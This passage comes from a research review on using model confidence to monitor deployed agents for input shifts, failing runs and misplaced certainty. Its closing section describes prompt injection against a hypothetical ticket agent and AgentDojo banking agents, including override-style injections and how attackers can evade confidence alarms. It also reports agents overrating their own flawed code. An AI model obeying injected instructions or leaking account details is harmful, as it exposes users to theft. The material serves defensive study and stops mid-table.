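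In these tests, the margin, or the gap between the two most likely options, was used only as an input to the learned risk score. The other inputs were entropy, the highest probability, the number of options and a measure of whether the model was about to write something other than an option number. For the smaller model, the score also included whether the answer changed when the options were reordered. The combined score detected about as many new tasks as the highest probability alone, but it reacted sooner on the larger model, after 13 items instead of 22.

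To test requests that no listed option covers, the researchers used messages to a digital assistant, half of which matched none of 15 listed intents. The correct answer for that half was a sixteenth option, "none of the above". The released models lost only four to five points of accuracy, partly because they often chose that option correctly. Three of the five signals still raised alarms in at least 97% of streams on the smaller model. These alarms may have had little to do with the uncovered requests, because the messages were also a new kind of text with a longer list of options.

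The new mix of labels made some news topics up to 100 times as common as others. None of the signals based on confidence or input distance detected this shift, because each article still resembled familiar ones and the model was as confident as before. The test on the chosen labels detected it after about 36 items. According to Saeed and colleagues, however, the shift didn't reduce accuracy. If the purpose was to detect errors, the label test therefore gave a false alarm, and the confidence signals were correct not to trigger one.

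Changes to the option list lowered accuracy, often without setting off a confidence alarm. The researchers reordered the options, reworded them or added a near-duplicate of one. On the smaller model as released, adding a near-duplicate cut accuracy from 73% to 59%. The highest-probability alarm detected only 34% of altered lists on the smaller model and 8% on the larger one, and it took more than 80 items to do so. Operators can log every change to the list of priorities or teams instead of relying on such an alarm.

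A complete switch is also easier to detect than a partial one. When half the later items were assistant messages, the highest-probability alarm on the larger model detected the switch in 34% of streams, compared with 94% when all of them were. Input distance still detected the partial switch in every stream. A product launch that affects a minority of tickets is closer to a partial switch.

### When every available answer is wrong

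Suppose the company closes one support team and removes it from the agent's list, but customers keep writing in about the problems it handled. Every answer the agent can give to those tickets is wrong. Saeed and colleagues created this situation by removing the correct option, then counted how often a system based on uncertainty would refuse to answer.

With the larger model, the system refused 17% of the questions whose correct option had been removed, compared with about 11% of ordinary familiar questions, so removing the correct answers hardly changed the refusal rate. With the smaller model, it refused 36% of the altered questions and 41% of the ordinary ones. These comparisons are rough because the altered questions were a small subset of the familiar ones. When the correct option is missing, the model can put its probability on the next best one.

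High confidence was also a poor guide to correctness on the new tasks. Of the 5% of answers in which the smaller model was most confident, 30% to 60% were wrong on Banking77 and Twitter-Fin. An operator who let the agent act alone only when its confidence was high would still have misrouted many tickets.

An alarm can reduce such errors without removing them. In one test, the system switched to a stricter confidence threshold after an alarm, to keep errors below 10% of the questions it answered. On MMLU, the switch reduced the share of streams that missed this target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

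### Changes of language and subject

An operator who has corrected a model's confidence scores on old tickets may want to know whether the correction still holds for new ones. Zollo and colleagues tested this with a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The model answers each question twice, and the operator records whether the two answers agree. The operator then fits a rising step function that converts the original score into the expected rate of agreement. After that, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

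They fitted the correction on one question set and tested it on other questions from the same set or on a different set. The table shows calibration errors in percentage points. The score in the last row comes from a probe trained to predict agreement, with the same correction then applied.

| Score | Maths, same set | Maths, other set | General questions, same set | General questions, other set |
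|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 10.2 | 10.1 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Stated confidence, uncorrected | 13.5 | 13.5 | 40.1 | 39.8 |
| Token probability, corrected | 4.5 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 18.0 |
| Probe, corrected | 4.6 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 15.7 |

On maths, applying the correction to another set made token probabilities worse than leaving them uncorrected. On general questions, the correction still helped, but only about half as much. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relationship between token probabilities and agreement differs between sets. The probe transferred better in both cases, although it was slightly worse than corrected token probabilities on familiar general questions.

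The language test used maths problems in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Arabic and Indonesian. The correction was fitted on one group, such as the Romance languages, and tested on the rest. The calibration error was 13.5 points for uncorrected token probabilities, 8.1 for corrected ones and 7.6 for the probe. A correction fitted on English tickets may therefore still be useful for Spanish tickets, at least if the task stays the same.

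Because the method needs no labels, the operator could refit it after a shift. In these tests, 400 questions, each answered twice, were enough, which is one day of tickets. The operator would then have to restart the baseline, since the new correction changes the scores. Like any score based on agreement, the refitted score would still miss mistakes that the agent makes every time.

Zollo and colleagues measured the size of the calibration error. They didn't feed the models a changing stream of questions, so we can't tell from their figures how quickly an operator would notice a new language or subject.

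### Shifts in the scores of safety classifiers

A safety classifier reads a message and returns the probability that it is unsafe. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitored these scores for two small models with 86 million parameters each and two language models, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion). Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed sample from the start of the stream.

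An alarm went off in all 800 streams, but Leong counts only 86.8% of them as valid. In the rest, the alarm went off before the change or also went off in a matching stream with no change. With the 100-score window, valid alarms came an average of 40 prompts after the change. The delay depended on both the classifier and the change. A switch to paraphrased harmful prompts took 28 to 35 prompts to detect with the small classifiers and 70 to 86 with the large ones. With Llama Guard, a switch to Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore, took 94 prompts to detect.

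These alarms don't show that the classifiers were failing, because even a perfect classifier's scores would have jumped when the prompts changed from harmless to mostly harmful. Leong describes the test as one of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. The scores also don't quite measure confidence, because 0.02 and 0.98 both mean that the classifier is sure. Leong cites other recent work in which small changes to a safety classifier's input embeddings made its accuracy collapse while its confidence stayed high, a failure that a chart of scores could miss entirely.

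Varied but harmless prompts also set off false alarms. Leong used one of the small classifiers to score 3,768 harmless prompts from several sources, including general chat, creative writing, code and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% because each source had a slightly different pattern of scores. The remedy is to set the threshold on traffic as varied as the agent will receive, so two quiet weeks of billing questions would be a poor baseline for the ticket agent.

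Leong also simulated shifts that affected only part of the traffic. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected at least 80% of the shifts only when about 20% or more of the prompts changed. CUSUM did so when only 4% changed, after about 930 prompts, or a little over two days of tickets. But the scores were simulated, and Leong advises checking CUSUM on mixed traffic before relying on it.

### How real users' requests change

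Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied natural changes instead of switching between test sets. They took requests from April 2023 to May 2024 from WildChat, a collection of about a million real requests to OpenAI models, and split them by date, place and user group. They grouped users by how early they had started and how often they wrote.

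Three open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were trained on each of 27 training sets, which produced 81 models. Each was compared with a model trained on requests like those in the test. For each of 192 combinations of training and test data, GPT-4o judged which of the two models gave the better reply to each of 100 requests.

The main measure of the shift was MAUVE, which compares how two sets of texts are distributed among clusters of embeddings. A value near 1 means the sets are very similar, and a value near 0 means they hardly overlap. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96.

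| Change | MAUVE | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later requests | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different user group | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Different place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

On average, a model lost 73% of its comparisons. The abstract describes this as a large drop in performance, but the figure doesn't measure a fall in accuracy, since a model can lose to a better-suited rival without getting worse itself. In the comparisons over time, the two models performed fairly similarly, partly because the rival's training data could include the same early months. The gap between places may also partly reflect language, since one of the sample requests from Paris is in French even though the researchers meant to keep only English ones.

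The size of the change in inputs poorly predicted the loss rate. Inputs differed less between user groups than between time periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high for user groups. Places differed far more than user groups did, but had the same loss rate. Within the time comparison, longer gaps between training and test came with larger shifts, and the older model lost more comparisons.

Seegmiller and Preum's main analysis measures the perplexity of the requests but not the models' confidence in their replies, so it can't show whether a confidence alarm would have gone off. Perplexity stayed close to its value for random samples even when MAUVE showed a large change. They suggest that the models had seen so much text in their original training that they assigned few requests a low probability. An operator who charts the perplexity of incoming tickets could therefore miss a change that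 a comparison of embeddings would detect.

### Watching the inputs instead

The input distance that Saeed and colleagues tested also uses embeddings. The monitor measures how far each item's embedding is from its nearest neighbours in a sample of familiar items. If the average distance rises, the inputs have changed. Distance detected new tasks about as often as the highest option probability did, and on the larger model it did so after 11 items instead of 22.

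But distance hardly helped to separate wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 on the smaller model and 0.50 on the larger one. Scores based on uncertainty reached 0.75 to 0.81. Saeed and colleagues originally included distance in their risk score but removed it because it was misleading. It overstated the risk of the assistant messages, which were far from familiar text but easy to answer, and understated the risk of some exam questions, which looked familiar but got confident wrong answers.

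This suggests using the two signals for different purposes. After a product launch, input distance could show that customers are writing about something new, even if only some tickets have changed. The agent's confidence could then help staff choose which tickets to check first, as long as they also check some high-confidence ones. Saeed and colleagues recommend combining distance with the test on chosen labels, because the two methods together detected all four kinds of shift.

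Some operators aren't allowed to read the inputs. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Microsoft uses in an office-software suite with hundreds of millions of users. Inside a protected environment, a language model summarises each request under headings such as purpose, subject, tone and expected length. These summaries and simple measurements such as word count give 21 descriptions of each request. Only the summaries leave the environment, and software counts them daily.

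For each heading, the system compares the live counts with those from a test set:

alignment = 1 − distance between the two distributions / average distance after random shuffling

A value of 1 means the distributions match, and the system sets negative values to 0. The overall score is a weighted average that gives less weight to headings that overlap. On requests to create Excel documents, an old handmade test set scored 0.28, while an artificial set built from the live counts scored 0.92. A judge model rated the product's accuracy 4.29 out of 5 on the old set but 3.71 on the artificial one, so the old set had probably made the product look better than it was. The fixed tickets that an operator reruns every day could become outdated in the same way.

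Levit and colleagues don't report how quickly the system detects a change or how often it raises a false alarm. Their results therefore support using summaries to compare test data with live traffic, but don't yet support using them as an early warning. The system also doesn't use the confidence of the model that answers the user.

The summaries are a poor guide to whether a particular answer is good. Levit and colleagues compared them with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on 5,293 requests. Seven of the headings gave a consistent signal, but the study's figures imply that even the best one removed less than 3% of the uncertainty about the rating. A large change in subject or tone may therefore leave users' satisfaction almost unchanged.

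Summaries are more useful for finding a cause. In a second study, users asking about Excel files seemed less satisfied when the answer depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styling. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own, but engineers who looked into them found that the software was leaving out some of this information before the model read the file. They restored much of it, and 8 of 20 sampled complaints then got a satisfactory answer. A fall in average confidence might have shown that something was wrong, but it couldn't have shown that formulas were missing.

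### Closed frontier models

These studies don't show how a closed frontier model's confidence changes when its inputs drift. All the confidence results above come from open-weight models, the largest of which has 14 billion parameters. Larger models may be better calibrated, but the Qwen3-4B results are a reason for caution. That model was more accurate than the smaller one on every new task, yet its confidence barely changed.

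One method that Zollo and colleagues tested could work with a closed model, because an operator would need only the text of the answers. A separate open-weight model, Gemma 3 4B, converts the question and the answer into embeddings, and a classifier trained on these embeddings predicts agreement. On familiar question sets, the average calibration error was 8.3 points, about the same as when the classifier used the answering model's own activations. The evidence so far comes from open models.

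Leong tested closed reasoning models as safety monitors and found a different way for a score to mislead. With a limit of 16 output tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no valid scores in 100 attempts, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. The software then filled in a default score. To return a valid score half the time, o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens on harmless prompts and 117 on harmful prompts with an added attack string. If an operator's tickets become longer or harder, more replies could come back empty, and the average score would move towards the default even if the model's confidence hadn't changed. The operator should therefore record empty replies as failures and chart them separately.

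## Whether confidence falls early enough within a run

Average confidence over many runs can show that an agent's inputs have changed, but to catch a mistake in a single run, the operator needs a warning during that run, preferably before the agent sends an e-mail or changes an account. Researchers have tested whether confidence can provide this warning by recording a score at every step and checking how well it predicts the run's outcome.

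### Combining the scores of a run's steps

A run produces many step scores, and the operator usually wants one number. Suppose the ticket agent takes five steps on a ticket, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.90. There are several ways to combine them:

- The mean is 0.86. In a long run, a single doubtful step barely changes it.
- The minimum is 0.60. It preserves the doubtful step, but long runs have more chances to contain one. If each step independently has a 5% chance of scoring below 0.70, 40% of 10-step runs will contain such a step, compared with 87% of 40-step runs.
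- The last step's score is 0.90. It ignores the earlier steps and isn't available until the run ends.
- The product is 0.44.

Multiplying the steps' chances of being right gives the chance that the whole run succeeds, if success requires every step to be right and the steps go wrong independently. But agents often notice a mistake and go back, so one wrong step may not ruin the run.

The product also falls as a run gets longer, even if the step scores don't change. If every step scores 0.97, the product is 0.97ⁿ after n steps, which is 0.74 after 10 steps and 0.30 after 40. If the ticket agent's runs grow from 10 steps to 15, the product falls from 0.74 to 0.63, even though each step still scores 0.97. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product, stays at 0.97 regardless of length.

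### Scores that measure run length

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested how much of the product's ability to detect failures comes from run length. GPT-5.1 attempted 100 tasks in each of three environments, under three different prompts, and stated its confidence at every step. Matsnev then replaced the stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1. In a second test, he replaced the combined score with 1 divided by the number of steps. Neither substitute contains any information about the model's confidence. These are the AUROCs across the three prompts:

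| Environment | Real confidences | Random numbers | 1 / number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | 0.900–0.962 | 0.916–0.944 | 0.957–0.991 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.781–0.879 | 0.712–0.814 | 0.735–0.835 |
| REAL (copies of real websites) | 0.455–0.657 | 0.395–0.540 | 0.375–0.529 |

On ALFWorld, random numbers detected failures about as well as the actual confidence scores, because failed runs were longer than successful ones. On WebShop, random numbers kept 75% to 84% of the actual scores' advantage over guessing. On REAL, the product of the actual scores was clearly better than guessing under only one of the three prompts, and most of that advantage disappeared when random numbers replaced the scores.

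(Matsnev's formula takes the nth root, which would make the score a geometric mean, but the results fit a plain product. The geometric mean of random numbers hardly depends on how many there are, so it couldn't have separated long runs from short ones.)

Run length is still useful evidence. A ticket that normally takes 8 steps and has now taken 30 probably deserves attention. But the operator can count steps without any confidence score, and a high AUROC for a product of confidence scores doesn't show that the model detected that it was failing.

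The last step's score doesn't automatically fall as a run gets longer, and it also did well in two of the three environments. Its AUROC was 0.849 to 0.949 on ALFWorld and 0.811 to 0.902 on WebShop, but only 0.424 to 0.733 on REAL. GPT-5.1's stated confidence therefore contained information about success in the first two, at least by the end of the run. No way of combining the scores was best everywhere, and Matsnev warns that the choice of combination can matter more than the method used to obtain the scores.

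### Confidence at each stage of a run

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how early in a run confidence starts to predict failure. They tested five open-weight models, ranging from 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, each with a search engine and a tool for reading web pages. The tasks were 200 questions about hard-to-find facts from the BrowseComp benchmark, 289 similar questions in Chinese, and 157 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted every task eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per run. Runs averaged 14 to 32 steps, depending on the task set.

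At every step, the model stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also computed perplexity, entropy and two measures of the most uncertain token in that step. They divided each run of at least 11 steps into tenths and calculated how well the scores up to each point predicted whether the final answer would be right.

At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the five scores had an AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest stated confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers that combined all five scores didn't beat stated confidence alone.

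The table shows the AUROC of each model's stated confidence. The last three rows come from a further test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer.

| Task and model | 20% of run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
| Web research, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
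| Web research, GLM-4.7 | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| Web research, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.876 |
| Web research, Kimi K2.6 | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.647 | 0.820 |
| Command line, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.674 | 0.655 | 0.710 | 0.851 |
| Command line, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| Command line, GLM-4.7 | 0.660 | 0.717 | 0.716 | 0.789 |

On average, 62 of every 100 web-research runs failed. Stopping every run whose confidence was below 80% at the halfway point would have caught about 38 of those failures, but it would also have stopped about 18 of the 38 runs that were going to succeed. At the end of the run, the same threshold caught only about 28 failures but gave just one or two false alarms.

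A live monitor also couldn't measure how far along a run is, because the run's total length is unknown until the agent stops. Step 15 could be the midpoint of a 30-step run or the end of a 15-step run.

### Why early doubt says little in web research

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search and tries another. In one run, the agent had to identify a former headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for Nobel laureates' schools, and then for both together. Its confidence fell over the first four steps, from 70% to 65%, 60% and 55%, then rose to 85%, 90% and 95% after it found the right man. An alarm that reacts to falling confidence would have interrupted this successful run just before the agent found him.

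A search for phrases like "try a different approach" found at least one such switch in 87% of the BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The true figures are probably higher, since the search found only 76% of the switches that people marked in a sample of 200 runs.

Confidence had almost no correlation with the outcome in the five steps before a run's last switch, but the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The same rise appeared within easy, medium and hard tasks. The rise fits the researchers' explanation, but steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence is more informative anyway. An operator also can't tell during a run whether a switch will be the last.

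In web research, confidence fell late and only slightly in runs that failed. Compared with its average over the first 70% of the run, final confidence was 6 points lower in failed runs and 15 points higher in successful ones. The main sign of failure was therefore that confidence did not rise near the end.

### How far the title holds

On the paper's command-line tasks, uncertainty already predicted failure with an AUROC between 0.655 and 0.781 halfway through a run. For Qwen3.5-122B, most of the signal available at the end of a run was present after a fifth of it. The paper's subtitle, "Early Uncertainty Cannot Predict Failure in Long-Horizon Agents", is therefore too strong even for its own data.

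Li and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether actions have lasting effects. An agent that reads a useless web page can try another, but one that has overwritten a file has to deal with the consequences. Path switching was less common on the command line, where it occurred in half of the runs, about twice per run on average. Like the command-line agents' actions, the ticket agent's e-mails and account changes persist. But it handles a ticket in a few steps, so the results may not apply to it.

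Even in web research, the AUROC for Kimi K2.6's confidence reached 0.671 at the halfway point. The researchers also had a separate model, GLM-5.1, read unfinished BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 and look for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. This monitor's AUROC was 0.622 after a tenth of the run and 0.680 halfway through, compared with 0.555 and 0.560 for stated confidence. Confidence was better only at the end, at 0.933 against 0.806. So these runs contained early evidence of failure that the agent's stated confidence did not reflect.

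The prompt's wording may also have weakened the early signal. The main prompt asked how likely the next step was to find useful information, not how likely the run was to succeed. The researchers tested two other prompts that did ask about the final answer, but on only one model and two task sets. Both also gave weak early predictions that improved sharply at the end.

The results therefore support a narrower claim: in web research, the usual confidence scores of these five models are poor early warnings.

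### Agents that predict their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where an agent has to fix a problem in a large existing codebase. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before the attempt, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code. It could read files but not run tests. In another version, the researchers told it to look for faults before giving its estimate.

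| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for faults | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for faults | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and their estimates barely separated good code from bad. Estimates made before the run ranked tasks slightly better than those made after it, despite using less information. With only 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case, the agent gave a task a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the code, it raised the estimate to 82%,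 but the code failed.

Confidence estimates made during a run are the closest test of the early-warning idea, and they give it little support. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 37% at halfway and 17% at three-quarters. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, whether or not the run later succeeded, so an alarm triggered by falling confidence would have gone off in most runs. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points).

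Gemini is a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 a quarter of the way through a run to 0.64 at the halfway point, while Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52 and GPT's stayed near 0.53.

The results on the programming tasks are weaker than those on the command-line tasks. This may be because the command-line agents reported their own confidence while seeing the output of their commands, whereas the reviewers of the programming tasks couldn't run anything. The programming tasks were also hard, and newer models have since replaced all three models.

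Telling the reviewer to look for faults lowered its estimates by 12 to 15 points, but lower estimates aren't always more informative. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good code (11 points) as for bad (12 points). The operator could have achieved this by correcting the scores afterwards, without the extra work. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for good code and 18 for bad, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The larger drops for bad code suggest a real improvement, though neither result was statistically significant.

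In one example, an agent had to make a book catalogue return an extra identifier, so it added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave this change an 85% chance of being correct. The fault-finding reviewer gave it 25% after following the data further and finding that a later function would drop the identifier, and the code did fail. Fault-finding review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary review.

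### Confidence at the moment of a mistake

These studies compare confidence with the outcome of the whole run. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) instead checks whether confidence falls at the step where a model goes wrong. Four open-weight models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved maths problems step by step. After each step, they gave confidence figures for that step and for everything so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first mistake in each solution without seeing those figures. It picked the same step as a check by hand in 28 of 30 cases.

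Across 2,017 solutions that contained a mistake, average confidence at the first wrong step was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. The table shows how often confidence in the solution so far fell by at least 10 points at the first mistake and at comparable correct steps.

| Model | At the first mistake | At correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8% | 0.3% |
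| Phi-4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Even for Llama, the best of the four, an alarm at 10 points would have missed more than 91% of the mistakes. When Theron compared steps at the same position in different solutions, the AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.561.

These models are small and work without tools. An agent that gets an error message or an empty search result has evidence that something went wrong, and its confidence may fall as a result. But the ticket agent would have no such evidence if it misread a ticket, e-mailed the wrong customer and got no error message.

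### Calibrators trained on finished runs

If simple combinations of step scores do badly, a trained one might do better. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, describe a calibrator that computes 48 features from the token log-probabilities of a whole run. They include how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its values at the first and last steps, and the number of steps. A logistic regression then turns them into a chance of success:

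confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈))

Here x₁ to x₄₈ are the features, and the weights w and the constant b come from past runs labelled as successes or failures. One version drops features that contribute little. A few hundred labelled runs can be enough to train a model this simple. In tests with 100 to 400 runs, the model had lower and steadier errors than neural networks trained on the same data.

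The calibrator improved ranking moderately. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.699 for the average log-probability of the last step. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figures were 0.706 and 0.614. Features of the first or last step were most often the strongest, but no feature was best on every task.

Zhang and colleagues also applied trained calibrators to other tasks without retraining them. This is the important test for the ticket agent's operator, because a calibrator trained on January's tickets has to work on June's. The table compares a transferred calibrator with one trained on the new task. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

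| Trained on | Applied to | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained there | Error, transferred | Error, trained there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.732 | 0.729 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.629 | 0.706 | 30.4 | 10.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | 0.792 | 0.816 | 8.1 | 4.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.645 | 0.644 | 50.4 | 3.1 |
| Seven task sets | GAIA | 0.647 | 0.686 | 11.8 | 14.2 |

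The calibrator transferred well from one set of factual questions to another, but not from factual questions to graduate science. On Humanity's Last Exam, it ranked the runs as well as a calibrator trained on that exam, but its scores were off by 50 points on average. A fixed alarm threshold would have been useless, although the operator could still have used the scores to choose which runs to check first. Training on seven task sets gave the best calibration on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, but not the best ranking.

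The method's main results come from finished runs, and several of its features describe the last step, so the results show better detection at the end of a run rather than earlier warning. The method also needs token log-probabilities for every step, which many of the newest commercial models don't provide.

### Training the agent on its own outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, changes the agent itself. During training, the agent states a confidence c at each step, and when the run ends it receives a reward for every one of those statements:

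reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Stating the true chance of success gives the highest average score. If that chance is 30%, stating 30% scores 0.79 on average, while stating 90% scores 0.43.

The first experiments used recorded runs of Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, WebShop and another text game, TextWorld. Training raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.517 to 0.681 on ALFWorld, from 0.578 to 0.722 on TextWorld and from 0.462 to 0.850 on WebShop. But run length affects these scores too, because every step counts as a success or failure depending on how its run ended. Failing runs tend to be longer, so late steps mostly belong to failures. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.787 on ALFWorld, 0.855 on TextWorld and 0.799 on WebShop, beating the trained confidence on the first two.

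Confidence still carried information after Hathidara removed everything that step number and output length could explain. Its AUROCs were 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, compared with 0.479 to 0.534 before training.

Training one confidence score also made another less reliable. Before training, token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence in all three environments. After training, its AUROC was 0.399 on TextWorld and 0.430 on WebShop, so the agent's token probabilities tended to be more concentrated on steps of failing runs than on steps of successful ones. An operator who monitors entropy would therefore have to check that it still predicts success after any further training.

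Hathidara then trained the agent on live runs in ALFWorld and measured AUROC on only the first three steps, where the run's length can't help predict the outcome. Four versions of the reward raised AUROC from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. This is a real early signal, and the training didn't make the agent noticeably worse at the tasks. Calibration error also fell sharply, but much of the drop came from the agent lowering its confidence in general. Its average stated confidence over all steps fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful runs.

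The improvement came from recognising hard tasks rather than failing attempts. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the early AUROC was 0.606 before training and 0.585 to 0.661 afterwards, with no significant gain. An agent with this skill could warn the operator at the start that it is likely to fail on a ticket, which would help the operator decide which tickets to give to staff. It couldn't reliably warn that an attempt at an ordinary ticket had started to go wrong.

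The result on TextWorld was more hopeful. After training there, the agent was also better during the first three steps at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. AUROC rose by 0.07, but the gain disappeared over the full run. Hathidara describes this as transfer to a second environment, but the agent was trained again on TextWorld, so only the training method transferred. The experiment doesn't show that an agent trained on one kind of task can predict its failures on another.

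This approach also requires more than a calibrator does, because the operator must be able to train the model and make several attempts at each task with known outcomes. The ALFWorld training used six attempts at each of four tasks in each of 120 rounds, or 2,880 runs. That is practical in a game that scores runs automatically, but much harder with customers' tickets.

### What to do with a low score

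An early warning is useful only if acting on it improves the outcome. In a second experiment, Theron overwrote the confidence figures in the unfinished maths solutions and let the models continue. Writing 10% instead of 95% after a wrong step raised the share of solutions that the models later corrected by 4 to 23 percentage points. Small models can therefore respond to a low confidence figure even when they don't produce one on their own. But writing a low figure after a correct step made them abandon valid reasoning and solve fewer problems, lowering the share solved by up to 23 percentage points.

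A monitor that feeds its alarms back to the agent can therefore do harm if many of the alarms are false, as they were halfway through the web-research runs. Li and colleagues compared two ways of using confidence on those tasks. One had the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence fell below 80% during a run. The other let the agent finish, then restarted the task if its final confidence was below 90% and told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. For about the same number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models on all three task sets.

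Restarting works for research because a discarded answer does no damage, but the ticket agent can't take back an e-mail. Its operator could have it prepare e-mails and account changes as drafts, and send or apply them only after checking its final confidence. The score would then be available before any harm is done, even though it comes at the end of the agent's work.

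## What confidence does when an agent obeys an injected instruction

Checking an agent's final confidence before sending its e-mails stops a hijacked run only if confidence falls when the agent obeys an attacker. Confidence may not fall if the injected instruction is clear.

### An injection that half works

An invented example shows how confidence can rise or fall. After reading a ticket, the ticket agent has two possible next actions. On an ordinary ticket, it can reply to the customer or look up the account again. On a ticket with an injection, it can reply or e-mail the account details to the attacker. The entropies are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

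| Ticket | Next actions | Entropy | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | Reply 0.90, look up account 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Injection half works | Reply 0.50, attacker's e-mail 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Injection works | Reply 0.02, attacker's e-mail 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Entropy is highest when the original instruction and the attacker's are evenly balanced. When the attacker's instruction clearly prevails, the agent looks more confident than it does on an ordinary ticket. A low-confidence alarm would therefore go off when the instructions are balanced but not when the attacker's prevails, even though the agent is then almost certain to send the e-mail.

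If an attacker sends 100 tickets of each kind and the agent picks its actions according to these probabilities, it obeys about 50 of the half-working injections and 98 of the others. The alarm catches only those 50, about a third of the 148 hijacked runs. The attacker can evade the alarm without knowing about it, because rewriting the text until the agent obeys more often also makes the agent more confident.

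*IterInject* (2026) found a similar pattern in 90 attacks on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B. Entropy was low when injections succeeded or failed outright and much higher when they partly succeeded.

### Confidence in hijacked banking agents

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, measured confidence in agents that really were hijacked. They used the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents work with simulated tools. Combining 16 user tasks with nine attacker goals, such as a fraudulent transfer, gave 144 cases. They delivered the injection in four ways, for a total of 576 scenarios:

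- a direct instruction in the result of a tool call
- an instruction to disregard what came before
- an instruction embedded in retrieved material, such as the note on a transaction
- a disguised instruction meant to get past security filters

The experiment covered nine open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. A run counted as hijacked if the agent called the tool the attacker wanted. The last three columns of the table cover only hijacked runs, and the log-probability and entropy are averages over the tokens of the tool call the attacker wanted.

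| Model | Hijacked | Obeyed at the next step | Mean log-probability | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
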